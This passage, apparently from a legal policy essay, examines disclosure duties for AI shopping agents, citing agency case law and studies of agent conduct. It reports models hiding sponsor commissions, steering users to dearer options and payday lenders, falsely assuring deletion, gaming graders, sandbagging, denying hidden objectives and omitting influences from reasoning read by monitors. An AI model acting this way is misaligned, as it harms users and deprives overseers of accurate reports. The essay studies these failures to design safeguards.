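In the United States, a legal agent who breaks an instruction generally has to tell the principal. DeMott's main example is *Merrill Lynch v. Cheng*, a 1990 federal appeals court decision. A stockbroker ignored a customer's instructions and bought too many stock options, which then fell in value. The broker admitted this and told the customer to choose between selling the options and sending more money to cover the debt. The court held that the broker had not disclosed enough, because the customer could also have rejected the unauthorised purchases. An adequate disclosure therefore tells the principal what remedies they have. If an AI agent orders the wrong record player, the deployer should tell the user that they can return it, and by when.

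English law is less demanding. In *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), Lever Brothers paid two senior managers a total of £50,000 to leave their jobs early. It then discovered that both had secretly traded in cocoa for their own profit, for which it could have dismissed them without compensation. A jury cleared the men of fraud, and the House of Lords ruled three to two that they could keep the money because they had no duty to reveal their own past breaches when they negotiated their departure.

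*Item Software v Fassihi* (2004) limited the effect of that ruling. Fassihi was sales and marketing director of a software distributor. He secretly tried to win its main supplier for a business of his own, while encouraging his managing director to press the supplier for better terms. The Court of Appeal held that he had breached his duty of loyalty by failing to disclose what he had done. The court reasoned that without such a duty, the company would have to spend money investigating him, and would get compensation only if it found out. Broadly, a company director in England now has to disclose their own misconduct, while an ordinary employee may still be able to rely on *Bell*.

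DeMott gives a similar reason for the American rule. People delegate because they cannot watch everything, and they shouldn't lose their rights because they didn't notice an agent's breach. This applies at least as strongly to software that can take hundreds of steps while its user is asleep. The deployer of an AI agent may have a reason to keep quiet about a breach, since an admission could become evidence against the deployer, even though the agent itself has no job or savings to protect.

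Admitting a mistake fully can also benefit the deployer. A principal cannot recover a loss they could have avoided, so a user who knows they can return the wrong record player but keeps it bears most of the resulting loss. In *Cheng*, the broker did not tell the customer about the right to reject the purchases, which increased the loss the customer could claim.

Leaving this duty to implication would be unwise. O'Hare (2019) points out in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* that even in the United States, courts have not settled whether a company's officers must keep its board informed. Delaware's corporation statute does not address the matter, and O'Hare proposes that companies write the duty into their bylaws. A statute or contract for AI agents can likewise expressly require the deployer to report the agent's breaches of instructions.

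### The record player, worked through

In Riedl and Desai's example, the agent chooses the $450 record player over the $425 one because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. Suppose that seller pays the provider 8% of the price, or $36, and the other seller pays nothing. The user is then $25 worse off and the provider is $36 better off.

The user would clearly want to know about the $425 offer, and the provider's deal bears directly on its loyalty. No superior duty prevents disclosure of either. The provider's best defence is that the agent did as the user asked, but setting a $500 ceiling doesn't mean the user wants to spend as close to $500 as possible. Riedl and Desai suggest that someone who sends an agent for groceries implicitly tells it to get them "at the best cost", and most people buying a record player would want the same.

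The facts are split between the model and the provider's commercial staff. The model received both listings, and perhaps an instruction to favour one seller, but may not have been given any information about the 8%. The staff know about the 8% but don't see individual purchases. The provider could truthfully say that its staff didn't know of a conflict in this sale and that its model had no information showing one. The "should know" standard rules out that excuse. The provider can easily fix the problem by labelling every listing from a seller that pays it, so that the software sends a notice whenever the agent is about to choose one.

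Before the purchase, the message could be as short as this: "Seller A has it for $425 and Seller B for $450. Seller B pays us a commission. Which would you like?" If the agent has already bought the item, it should also explain how to return it and what that would cost.

The $450 offer may also be the better one, perhaps because the cheaper machine is second-hand or would take a month to arrive. The agent can then reasonably recommend the $450 offer. The provider should still disclose the commission from the seller, because the user cannot otherwise judge whether it influenced the recommendation.

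If the provider were a legal agent, the user could claim the $36 without proving any loss, which matters when the more expensive item is arguably worth its price.

### What models do with a conflict of interest

The sponsorship tests mentioned earlier suggest that most models do not tell users about such deals by default, so deployers may still need a duty to disclose them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had each of the 23 models play a flight-booking assistant for a site that earned commission from a few airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias toward a brand wouldn't distort the results, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user profile.

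In one experiment, the user asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another, the user asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if it did, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. Across the 19 models for which they report this, the average rate of concealment was 65%.

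The results for five models show why a drafter should treat steering and concealment as separate problems. The ranges cover different user profiles and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
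| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

Of the five models, Grok steered users the most and hid the sponsorship the least, while Claude did the reverse. A regulator would therefore rank Claude first if it tested only for steering and last if it tested only for disclosure. Companies have since released newer models, so these rankings may no longer hold, but both tests are easy to repeat.

The models made no detectable false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a ban on lying would not have covered any of this. Only a positive duty to disclose would have helped. Some models also treated people differently according to their apparent wealth. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. No user could discover this difference from a single conversation, so a deployer would have to find it through testing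 and disclose it in general terms.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. This result comes from one old model, but it is a reason to be wary of exempting small commissions from disclosure because they seem to do little harm.

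The exact rates of concealment are uncertain because both teams used language models to judge whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. Given the same 1,000 replies, one judge classified 5% as concealing it and another 34%. An early version of Maier and colleagues' test wrongly showed almost no concealment because the judge was given the tested model's working text, which mentioned the sponsors, although the answer to the user did not. A drafter can avoid both problems by requiring a fixed label next to the price in the message to the user.

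*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) examined 1,536 answers from commercial chatbots to real shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers asked again. A user who later finds a better offer therefore can't infer that someone paid for the worse one to be recommended, since it may have been chosen by chance. Only a company with access to the contracts can determine whether someone paid.

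Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* tests whether a model behaves better when it is told its duties explicitly. The model receives a contract that lists duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, along with a file of the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. It works through 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Seven programs check specific points, such as whether a seller's payment influenced the choice or whether the user had a chance to confirm a transaction, and a language model judges the response as a whole.

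GPT-4o mini passed the overall judgment in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Unexpectedly, its failures were mostly refusals to do tasks that the user had authorised. It also scored 100% on conflicts of interest, but only three scenarios tested for them, far too few to show that a written duty works. Wu and colleagues found that such a duty can fail. When they told models to act only in the customer's interest, most improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Still, Greenwood's method is useful to a drafter because it turns "be loyal" into a rule that a program can check, such as a requirement to disclose any seller's payment that influences a recommendation.

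### Choosing what triggers a disclosure

Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks how often the agent should report back or seek consent. Section 8.11 would base the answer on what the user would want to know, but an engineer can't program that standard directly. A workable duty lists events that software can detect and specifies, for each one, when the user must be told and what the message must contain.

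| Event | When to tell the user | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| The agent departs from an instruction | Before the step if possible, otherwise as soon as the software detects it | The instruction, what happened instead, and how to undo it |
| A company behind the agent gains from the choice | Before the user is committed | Who pays whom, and the best alternative the agent found |
| The next step is irreversible | Before the step, with a pause for approval | What will change and what it will cost |
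| The agent hands work to another agent | Beforehand if the other agent can spend money or see private data, otherwise in the final summary | Who runs the other agent and what it may do |
| The instructions or the facts are unclear | Before any choice that depends on them | The competing readings or the conflicting facts |
| The agent refuses an instruction | At once | What it will not do, and why |

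Detecting a departure from instructions requires something to compare the agent's actions with. Greenwood's file of limits and preferences provides that. If the file contains "spend no more than $500" and "ask before deleting anything", ordinary software can check each action against those rules and send the notice, whether or not the model detected the breach.

The trigger for irreversible steps needs a narrow definition because even sending an email is irreversible, and a user who had to approve every message might save little effort by using an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that a general requirement of human approval would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A drafter could limit the trigger to legal commitments, payments above a chosen amount and deletions without a backup.

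When an agent hands work to another agent, the user may lose track of who is responsible. Under the Restatement, a legal agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent that passes a booking to another copy of itself creates little new risk, so notifying the user every time would be a nuisance. Passing the user's card details to another company's agent creates more risk, so the user should be told.

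The trigger for disclosing uncertainty should depend on outside signs rather than the model's stated confidence. Such signs include two shops listing different specifications for the same product, or a request for "the usual" from a user who has never ordered before. They are more reliable than stated confidence, since Cheong and colleagues cite several studies in which language models expressed high confidence in wrong answers.

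### The case against more notices

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. Legislators like it because it seems cheap and leaves people free to choose, so the notices multiply. Few people read them, and those who do often lack the knowledge to use them. AI agents could make this much worse. Reading ten notices a day at thirty seconds each would take about thirty hours a year, which is a lot for someone who delegated to save time.

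Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can do harm even when people read it. Their participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could hide it. The guessers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed worse than those who knew nothing of it. The advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them licence to exaggerate, and they may also have expected the guessers to discount what they said.

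Both objections are strong against a general warning at sign-up, but weaker against a message that lets the user choose between $425 and $450. Such a message takes a few seconds to read, arrives when the user can act on it, and is necessary only when a conflict affects an actual choice. The user also doesn't have to work out how much to discount biased advice, which the guessers failed to do. A notice about a conflict should therefore include the best alternative. This helps less with products that are hard to compare, such as pension plans, because users would still have to guess the size of the bias.

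It is unclear whether an AI agent would exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, as the human advisers did. An agent may not feel morally licensed to exaggerate, as a person might, but a company could tune its agent to sell harder once a disclosure has made users wary. The coin-jar experiment would be easy to adapt to models, and researchers should do so before a legislature relies on these notices.

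Maier and colleagues offer some evidence that comparison helps. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. But most of that improvement may come from asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, since that instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4%. A disclosure duty mainly protects users who don't know to give this instruction.

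Disclosure may also change what companies do, even if few users read it. A deployer might drop a deal with a seller rather than disclose it before every affected purchase, and consumer groups could collect the notices and compare companies. This seems plausible, though none of the experiments above tested it.

Disclosure protects users least when they have no good alternative. In Wu and colleagues' final experiment, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them more than 60% of the time. In Maier and colleagues' version, the open-weight models promoted such a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Labeling the recommendation "sponsored" would do little to help someone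 who needs money that evening and can't shop around. A legislature would protect that person better by forbidding the promotion.

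## Getting the agent to report its own conduct

A deployer's software can send a notice when a payment passes a limit, but many failures don't trigger such a rule. An agent may search only half the shops it was asked to search, or report a job as finished when it isn't. The easiest way to learn of these failures would be for the agent to report them itself. A disclosure duty can rely on self-reports only if models can give accurate ones, including when the truth reflects badly on the agent.

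### What an agent "knows"

Section 8.11 covers facts that a legal agent knows or should know. Kolt thinks it reasonable to require AI agents to disclose material information, but finds it unclear how anyone would determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". The common law also expects the agent to prove that it disclosed enough. A deployer with that burden of proof would have to resolve what Kolt calls an open scientific question about its model.

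One difficulty is that a model can fail to use a fact it learned in training. If its training data included a safety recall of the $450 record player, the model might describe the recall correctly when asked, yet never mention it while comparing prices.

An agent can also have information in one conversation that it lacks in another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in the channel where they had already been talking. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent could not access the earlier conversation, accepted him as the owner and deleted its own files on his orders.

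As Kolt summarises it, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) suggests that the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents and apply objective standards, even if the software has no intentions of its own. For disclosure, a court would ask what a reasonable agent in the same position would have known and passed on. A reasonable buyer checks for recalls, so the absence of a recall from the model's output would be no defence.

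But an objective standard needs a baseline. Courts know roughly what a careful broker does from licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such baseline, and that a high benchmark score doesn't establish what counts as competent conduct. For now it would be easier to apply the standard to the deployer and ask what a reasonable firm would have made its agent check, record and report. That would settle who is responsible for an omission, but the user would still depend on the agent's account being true.

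### Four gaps in an agent's account

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot reliably fulfil the duty of disclosure. They say that agents judge their own uncertainty poorly, explain their reasoning unreliably, are confused about their own state and cannot forecast what a task will cost. The evidence is stronger for some of these weaknesses than for others, and deployers can work around several of them.

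**Uncertainty.** A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Cheong and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that larger models can be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Calibration breaks down on open-ended questions, and is even worse when the model states its confidence in words. Most of an agent's work is open-ended, and the user reads its confidence in words. A message such as "I'm 95% sure this is in stock" should therefore not count as adequate disclosure unless the deployer has tested how often such messages are right.

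**Reasoning.** Experiments on faithfulness show that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer.

The best evidence on how agents report their own state comes from Shapira and colleagues, who had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break a handful of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same program that deleted the Meta researcher's emails, and had email accounts, files and a chat server. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are.

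One agent, called Ash, published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and demanded that Ash delete everything it held about the researchers. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone". But the names were still in the text of the current session, which the software keeps separately. Another researcher noticed the inconsistency when Ash acknowledged knowing Alex.

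Cheong and colleagues take this to mean that the agent did not understand the difference between stored memory and session text. They omit Shapira and colleagues' report that Ash explained the difference accurately when challenged, although by then the explanation looked like an excuse. The model could evidently produce the correct information but didn't do so when it gave the assurance. A more specific question, such as "Where might copies of these names remain?", might have got a true answer the first time.

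Ash made a similar mistake with an email. A researcher who was not its owner sent it a made-up password and asked it to keep this secret, then to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup and reported the secret deleted. This cut off Ash's access to its email, but the owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. The next day the owner asked for a summary of the previous day to post online, and Ash's post included the phrase "Nuclear options work".

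Ash could have given both false assurances without intending to deceive. Each time, it took an action and reported a result it had not confirmed. A deployer could forbid this by letting the agent write "deleted" only after a program has searched for the item and not found it. Otherwise, the agent should report only the step it took: "I removed the names from my memory file. I have not checked anywhere else."

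**Cost.** The thirtyfold variation between runs mentioned earlier comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems and counted tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers bill. Thirtyfold was the largest difference, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

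The models were poor at forecasting their own token usage. Bai and colleagues let each model look through the code before estimating, but the correlation between estimated and actual usage never exceeded 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task.

Measuring an agent's costs works better than asking the model to predict them. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five coding tasks, varying the instructions and how long the model reasoned. With the same instructions and reasoning settings, most runs cost between about three-quarters and four-thirds of the usual amount. One 11-cent trial run, combined with results from the other tasks, predicted the cost under different instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with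 161% without the trial run. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 made it high enough in nine cases out of ten, so a deployer that expected a job to cost 50 cents would quote a ceiling of 95 cents.

These results cover only one model and five tasks, but they make a duty to estimate costs look more workable for a firm that runs similar jobs repeatedly. The method is of little use for buying a single record player, because the trial run is already an attempt to buy it.

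### Training a model to confess

Models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program (the reward model) rates each answer and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer that only looks right can score well, and admitting a shortcut may lower the score. Training can therefore teach a model to take shortcuts and not report them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After the model has answered, a further message tells it to write a report on the answer. The report, or confession, has three parts:

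- the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether the answer followed each one
- any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission. This goes further than the reduced penalties that some authorities offer firms that report themselves.

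In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had difficulty with this and labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" regardless of its real length, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In the confession, it listed the word counts among its instructions and reported that it had not met them.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when a model can fool the grader of its work, telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the grader of its confession. Suppose a model can properly solve a hard programming task 10% of the time, but can fool the grader by cheating 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Falsely denying the cheating in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But an honest admission can point to the exact line of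 code that cheats, which is easy to write and check. If the grader accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than denial.

OpenAI tested this by using a grader that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which appeared to improve but actually got worse. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it reported nearly all its failures to meet the word counts.

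This evidence is strong for misconduct that is easy to demonstrate once someone points it out. It is weaker for misconduct that the grader would never suspect, or could not recognise even when told about it. A report that everything went well is as hard to check as the work itself, so a model that can predict which faults a grader will miss could be rewarded for a report that omits them.

The arrangement also depends on not penalizing the model for what it admits. If a developer used confessions to lower the scores of the answers they describe, training would again reward the model for hiding misconduct. A developer that wants to train misconduct away therefore needs other evidence of it.

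### What the tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to get it to cheat, break instructions, invent facts or scheme. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the model is now more than a year old.

A follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right before training, and training changed little. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to list the misbehaviour as a definite failure, where earlier it had often written that it was unsure. This suggests that the training made reports more thorough and definite, which is useful to a reader, but it is less clear that it made a dishonest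 model honest.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) test dishonesty more directly in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half the cases and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. When asked directly afterwards, the untrained model denied having a hidden objective every time. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the runs that had no hidden objective. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details,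 depending on the task.

The airline task resembles the record-player case, so the result is encouraging, but it has limits that matter to a drafter:

- The training did not stop the model from pursuing hidden objectives, so the visitors would still have had the expensive flights.
- The model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. A user would also need to know what it actually did.
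- The wording of the questions mattered. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, while opening with "What is your secret objective?" produced more denials and refusals. Questions about whether the model had done harm worked least well.
- Each hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. A bias that the model picked up in training might be harder to report, because there is no text to repeat.

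Chaurasia, Tan and Li, who studied the method further in spring 2026, note that it also causes the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training. This is unsurprising, since half of the training conversations began with a wrong answer. A deployer shouldn't have to make its agent less accurate to make it more candid, and OpenAI's method avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model to give wrong answers.

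Both methods produce a report after the event, when it is too late for the user to stop a payment. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag misconduct as it happened. The share of test runs in which GPT-4.1 misbehaved successfully and undetected fell from 56% to 6%, with almost no false reports on clean runs.

### Reading the error rates

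To see what such figures mean for someone who receives the reports, suppose a deployer's agent completes 1,000 runs and commits misconduct in 5% of them. It admits 80% of the misconduct and falsely reports misconduct in 2% of the clean runs.

| | Agent reports misconduct | Agent reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct occurred | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean run | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

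The deployer receives 59 reports, 40 true and 19 false. Ten cases go unreported. If checking a run takes five minutes, the deployer can check all the reports in about five hours, while checking every run would take 83 hours. Self-reports can therefore save much of the time spent on monitoring, even when about a third of them are wrong.

About 1% of runs without a report still involve misconduct, compared with 5% of all runs. That rate may be low enough for a shopping agent, but probably not for one that moves a company's money, particularly if the cases it fails to report are the expensive ones.

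On OpenAI's measure, this agent would score 1%, because 10 of the 1,000 runs contain a breach that it fails to admit. Yet it fails to admit one in five of its breaches. Similarly, the 4.4% figure would mean that the model failed to confess about 9% of its breaches if half the answers in OpenAI's tests had broken an instruction, but 44% if only a tenth had. A statute that sets a standard for self-reports should therefore specify both the share of actual breaches that the agent must admit and the share of clean runs that it may wrongly report as breaches.

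False reports become a bigger problem as agents improve. If misconduct in the example fell to 0.5% of runs and the other rates stayed the same, the deployer would receive about 4 true reports and 20 false ones. Users who got all these reports directly might soon ignore them. It would be better for the deployer to check most reports first and pass on the confirmed ones. Urgent reports should go to the user at once, marked as unconfirmed, because a deleted file, for example, may be recoverable for only a few days.

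### Honest mistakes and concealed acts

A user needs to know that an agent deleted their emails, whether the agent misread the instruction or ignored it. Training models to confess does not work equally well in both cases. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues expect deliberate misconduct to be easier to confess, since a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence.

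We would expect the reverse from human agents, who more readily admit a mistake they have noticed than a theft. The deployer of a model trained to confess should worry at least as much about errors the model has not recognised as about deliberate misconduct. Ash's statement that the record was gone is probably such an error, because a confession written at that moment might well have repeated it.

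The training used by Li and colleagues probably does little for such errors. The wrong answers in their conversations are called mistakes, but the researchers had supplied these answers to school-level questions in advance, and Chaurasia and colleagues describe them as lies. The model practised admitting falsehoods that it could recognise when asked. That may explain why the habit carried over to hidden objectives, but it gives no reason to expect better reports of errors the model can't recognise. Deployers need other ways to find those, such as clearer instructions and checks on the result.

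A partial admission can also make a concealed act look like a mistake. Barak and colleagues tested for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions in this test appeared to get worse after training, but when the researchers read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit.

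In the record-player case, a similar report would be "I bought the $450 model although a $425 one was available". The user could then return the record player, but would not learn that the agent is likely to do the same next time. A reporting form should therefore ask separately what happened and whether any instruction favoured that choice. Even a good form has gaps, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer every question honestly and still omit something nobody thought to ask about.

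A confession may also fail to expose a conflict of interest. OpenAI's method has the model report whether it followed its instructions. If the deployer's system prompt instructs the agent to favour a seller and the agent obeys, it could truthfully report that it complied, unless it treats getting the user a good price as an implicit instruction. Li and colleagues show that training can get a model to reveal such an instruction even when the model is told to conceal it, but a deployer that wrote the instruction has little reason to pay for that training. The deployer could also disclose its system prompt without the model's help.

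## Reading the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can contain information that no confession form covers, such as a remark that the system prompt favours one seller. Experiments since 2023 have found this text to be excellent evidence in some settings and nearly useless in others. Its usefulness depends largely on how hard the task is, how the developer trained the model, and whether the provider lets anyone read the original text.

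### Why the reasoning may contain more than the report

In Maier and colleagues' flight-booking tests, anyone who could read the model's working text would have found the sponsors that its answer left out.

Models write out their reasoning partly because they need to. Andresen compares this text to scratch paper in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single pass, the calculation that produces its next small piece of text. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step, as a pupil does in long multiplication. If misconduct takes several such steps, some of them should therefore appear in the text. A monitor that reads them in time can stop the action, as Delaney, Guest and Araujo point out in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whereas a confession usually comes afterwards.

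Models sometimes write out their reasoning because they can't do the task otherwise, and sometimes out of habit when they don't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the first case necessity and the second propensity. Necessity is more dependable because a model that skips the writing fails the task, while training can change a propensity.

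A model's written reasoning is more likely to expose elaborate misconduct than the small, routine bias that costs a shopper $25, which is a problem for enforcing a consumer duty. A model can compare $425 with $450 without writing out any steps. It could pick up a preference for one seller from the system prompt, choose the $450 listing in a single pass, and then write a sentence about build quality that had nothing to do with the choice. But it would need to work out a plan to spread a company's orders among sponsors without crossing any approval limit, and that work would probably leave traces in the reasoning.

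Reading the model's reasoning can still help show why it acted as it did. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, accepts in the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that a model with a long-term aim of its own could in principle behave exactly like one that is merely gaming a test. A deployer that saw only the actions could not tell which it was dealing with, and would not know whether to expect the same behavior elsewhere.

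### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by planting a cue. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. If it doesn't, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

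Turpin, Michael and colleagues originated this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one cue that was easy to miss, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. In one example, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. Without the cue, it correctly connected the phrase with football's 18-yard box. With the cue pointing to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. This looks like an honest mistake, and nothing in it would make a reader suspect the order of the examples. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

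Some switches happen by chance, and a careful test has to allow for them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After a cue is added, it switches to the cued option on 24 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 4. About 4 of the 24 switches to the cued option are then probably due to chance, and the cue caused the other 20. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 5 cases, the rate of faithful accounts is 5 out of 20, or 25%, not 5 out of 24.

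In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test two models trained specifically to reason in writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One kind of cue was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which is close to what a principal would most want to hear about. Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's written reasoning was longer on average when it left out a cue it had used, so length isn't a sign of candour.

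Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a planted cue to a wrong answer earned full reward. The models learned to exploit the cue in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that people should stop treating written reasoning as an explanation. Of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they examined, about a quarter treated the technique as a way to interpret the model. In one of their counterexamples, a model gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so a computation missing from the written reasoning must have produced the 13. They recommend checking written reasoning against evidence of what caused the answer, which a cue test does on a small scale.

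This argument is a good reason not to let a deployer satisfy a duty to give reasons by handing over the text. It is a weaker objection to using the text as evidence, because what the agent mentions is better evidence than what it omits. If the agent writes that Seller B pays a commission, the deployer can hardly maintain that the agent had no such information. But the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the commission had no influence. Suppose a commission influences 40% of an agent's choices, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Among the choices where the reasoning doesn't mention the commission, it still influenced 33%.

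### Tasks that take many written steps

The cues in these tests were easy to use, and a model could follow a professor's hint without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with cues that were harder to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reports that when a model had to write out the steps to use a cue, its reasoning almost always showed that it was using the cue. This fits the scratch-paper account and suggests that the low percentages from the earlier tests do not carry over to hard tasks.

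*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a larger set of tests, which fall into three kinds. Intervention tests change something in the task and check whether a monitor reading the reasoning can tell that the change affected the model. Process tests use problems with few possible solution methods and check whether the reasoning shows the method the model must have used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a feature of the result, such as a hidden flaw in a program. The score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of clean cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. This is a sensible model for a statutory standard because a provider cannot score well with a monitor that flags too little or too much.

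Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. Outsiders can now repeat much of this work because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for computing the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

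The evidence from hard tasks is less reassuring for newer models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on their findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. Nearly everything a shopping agent has to decide is easier than that, so it may not need to write down much of its reasoning about an ordinary purchase.

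Taylor and colleagues also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use, without such instructions.

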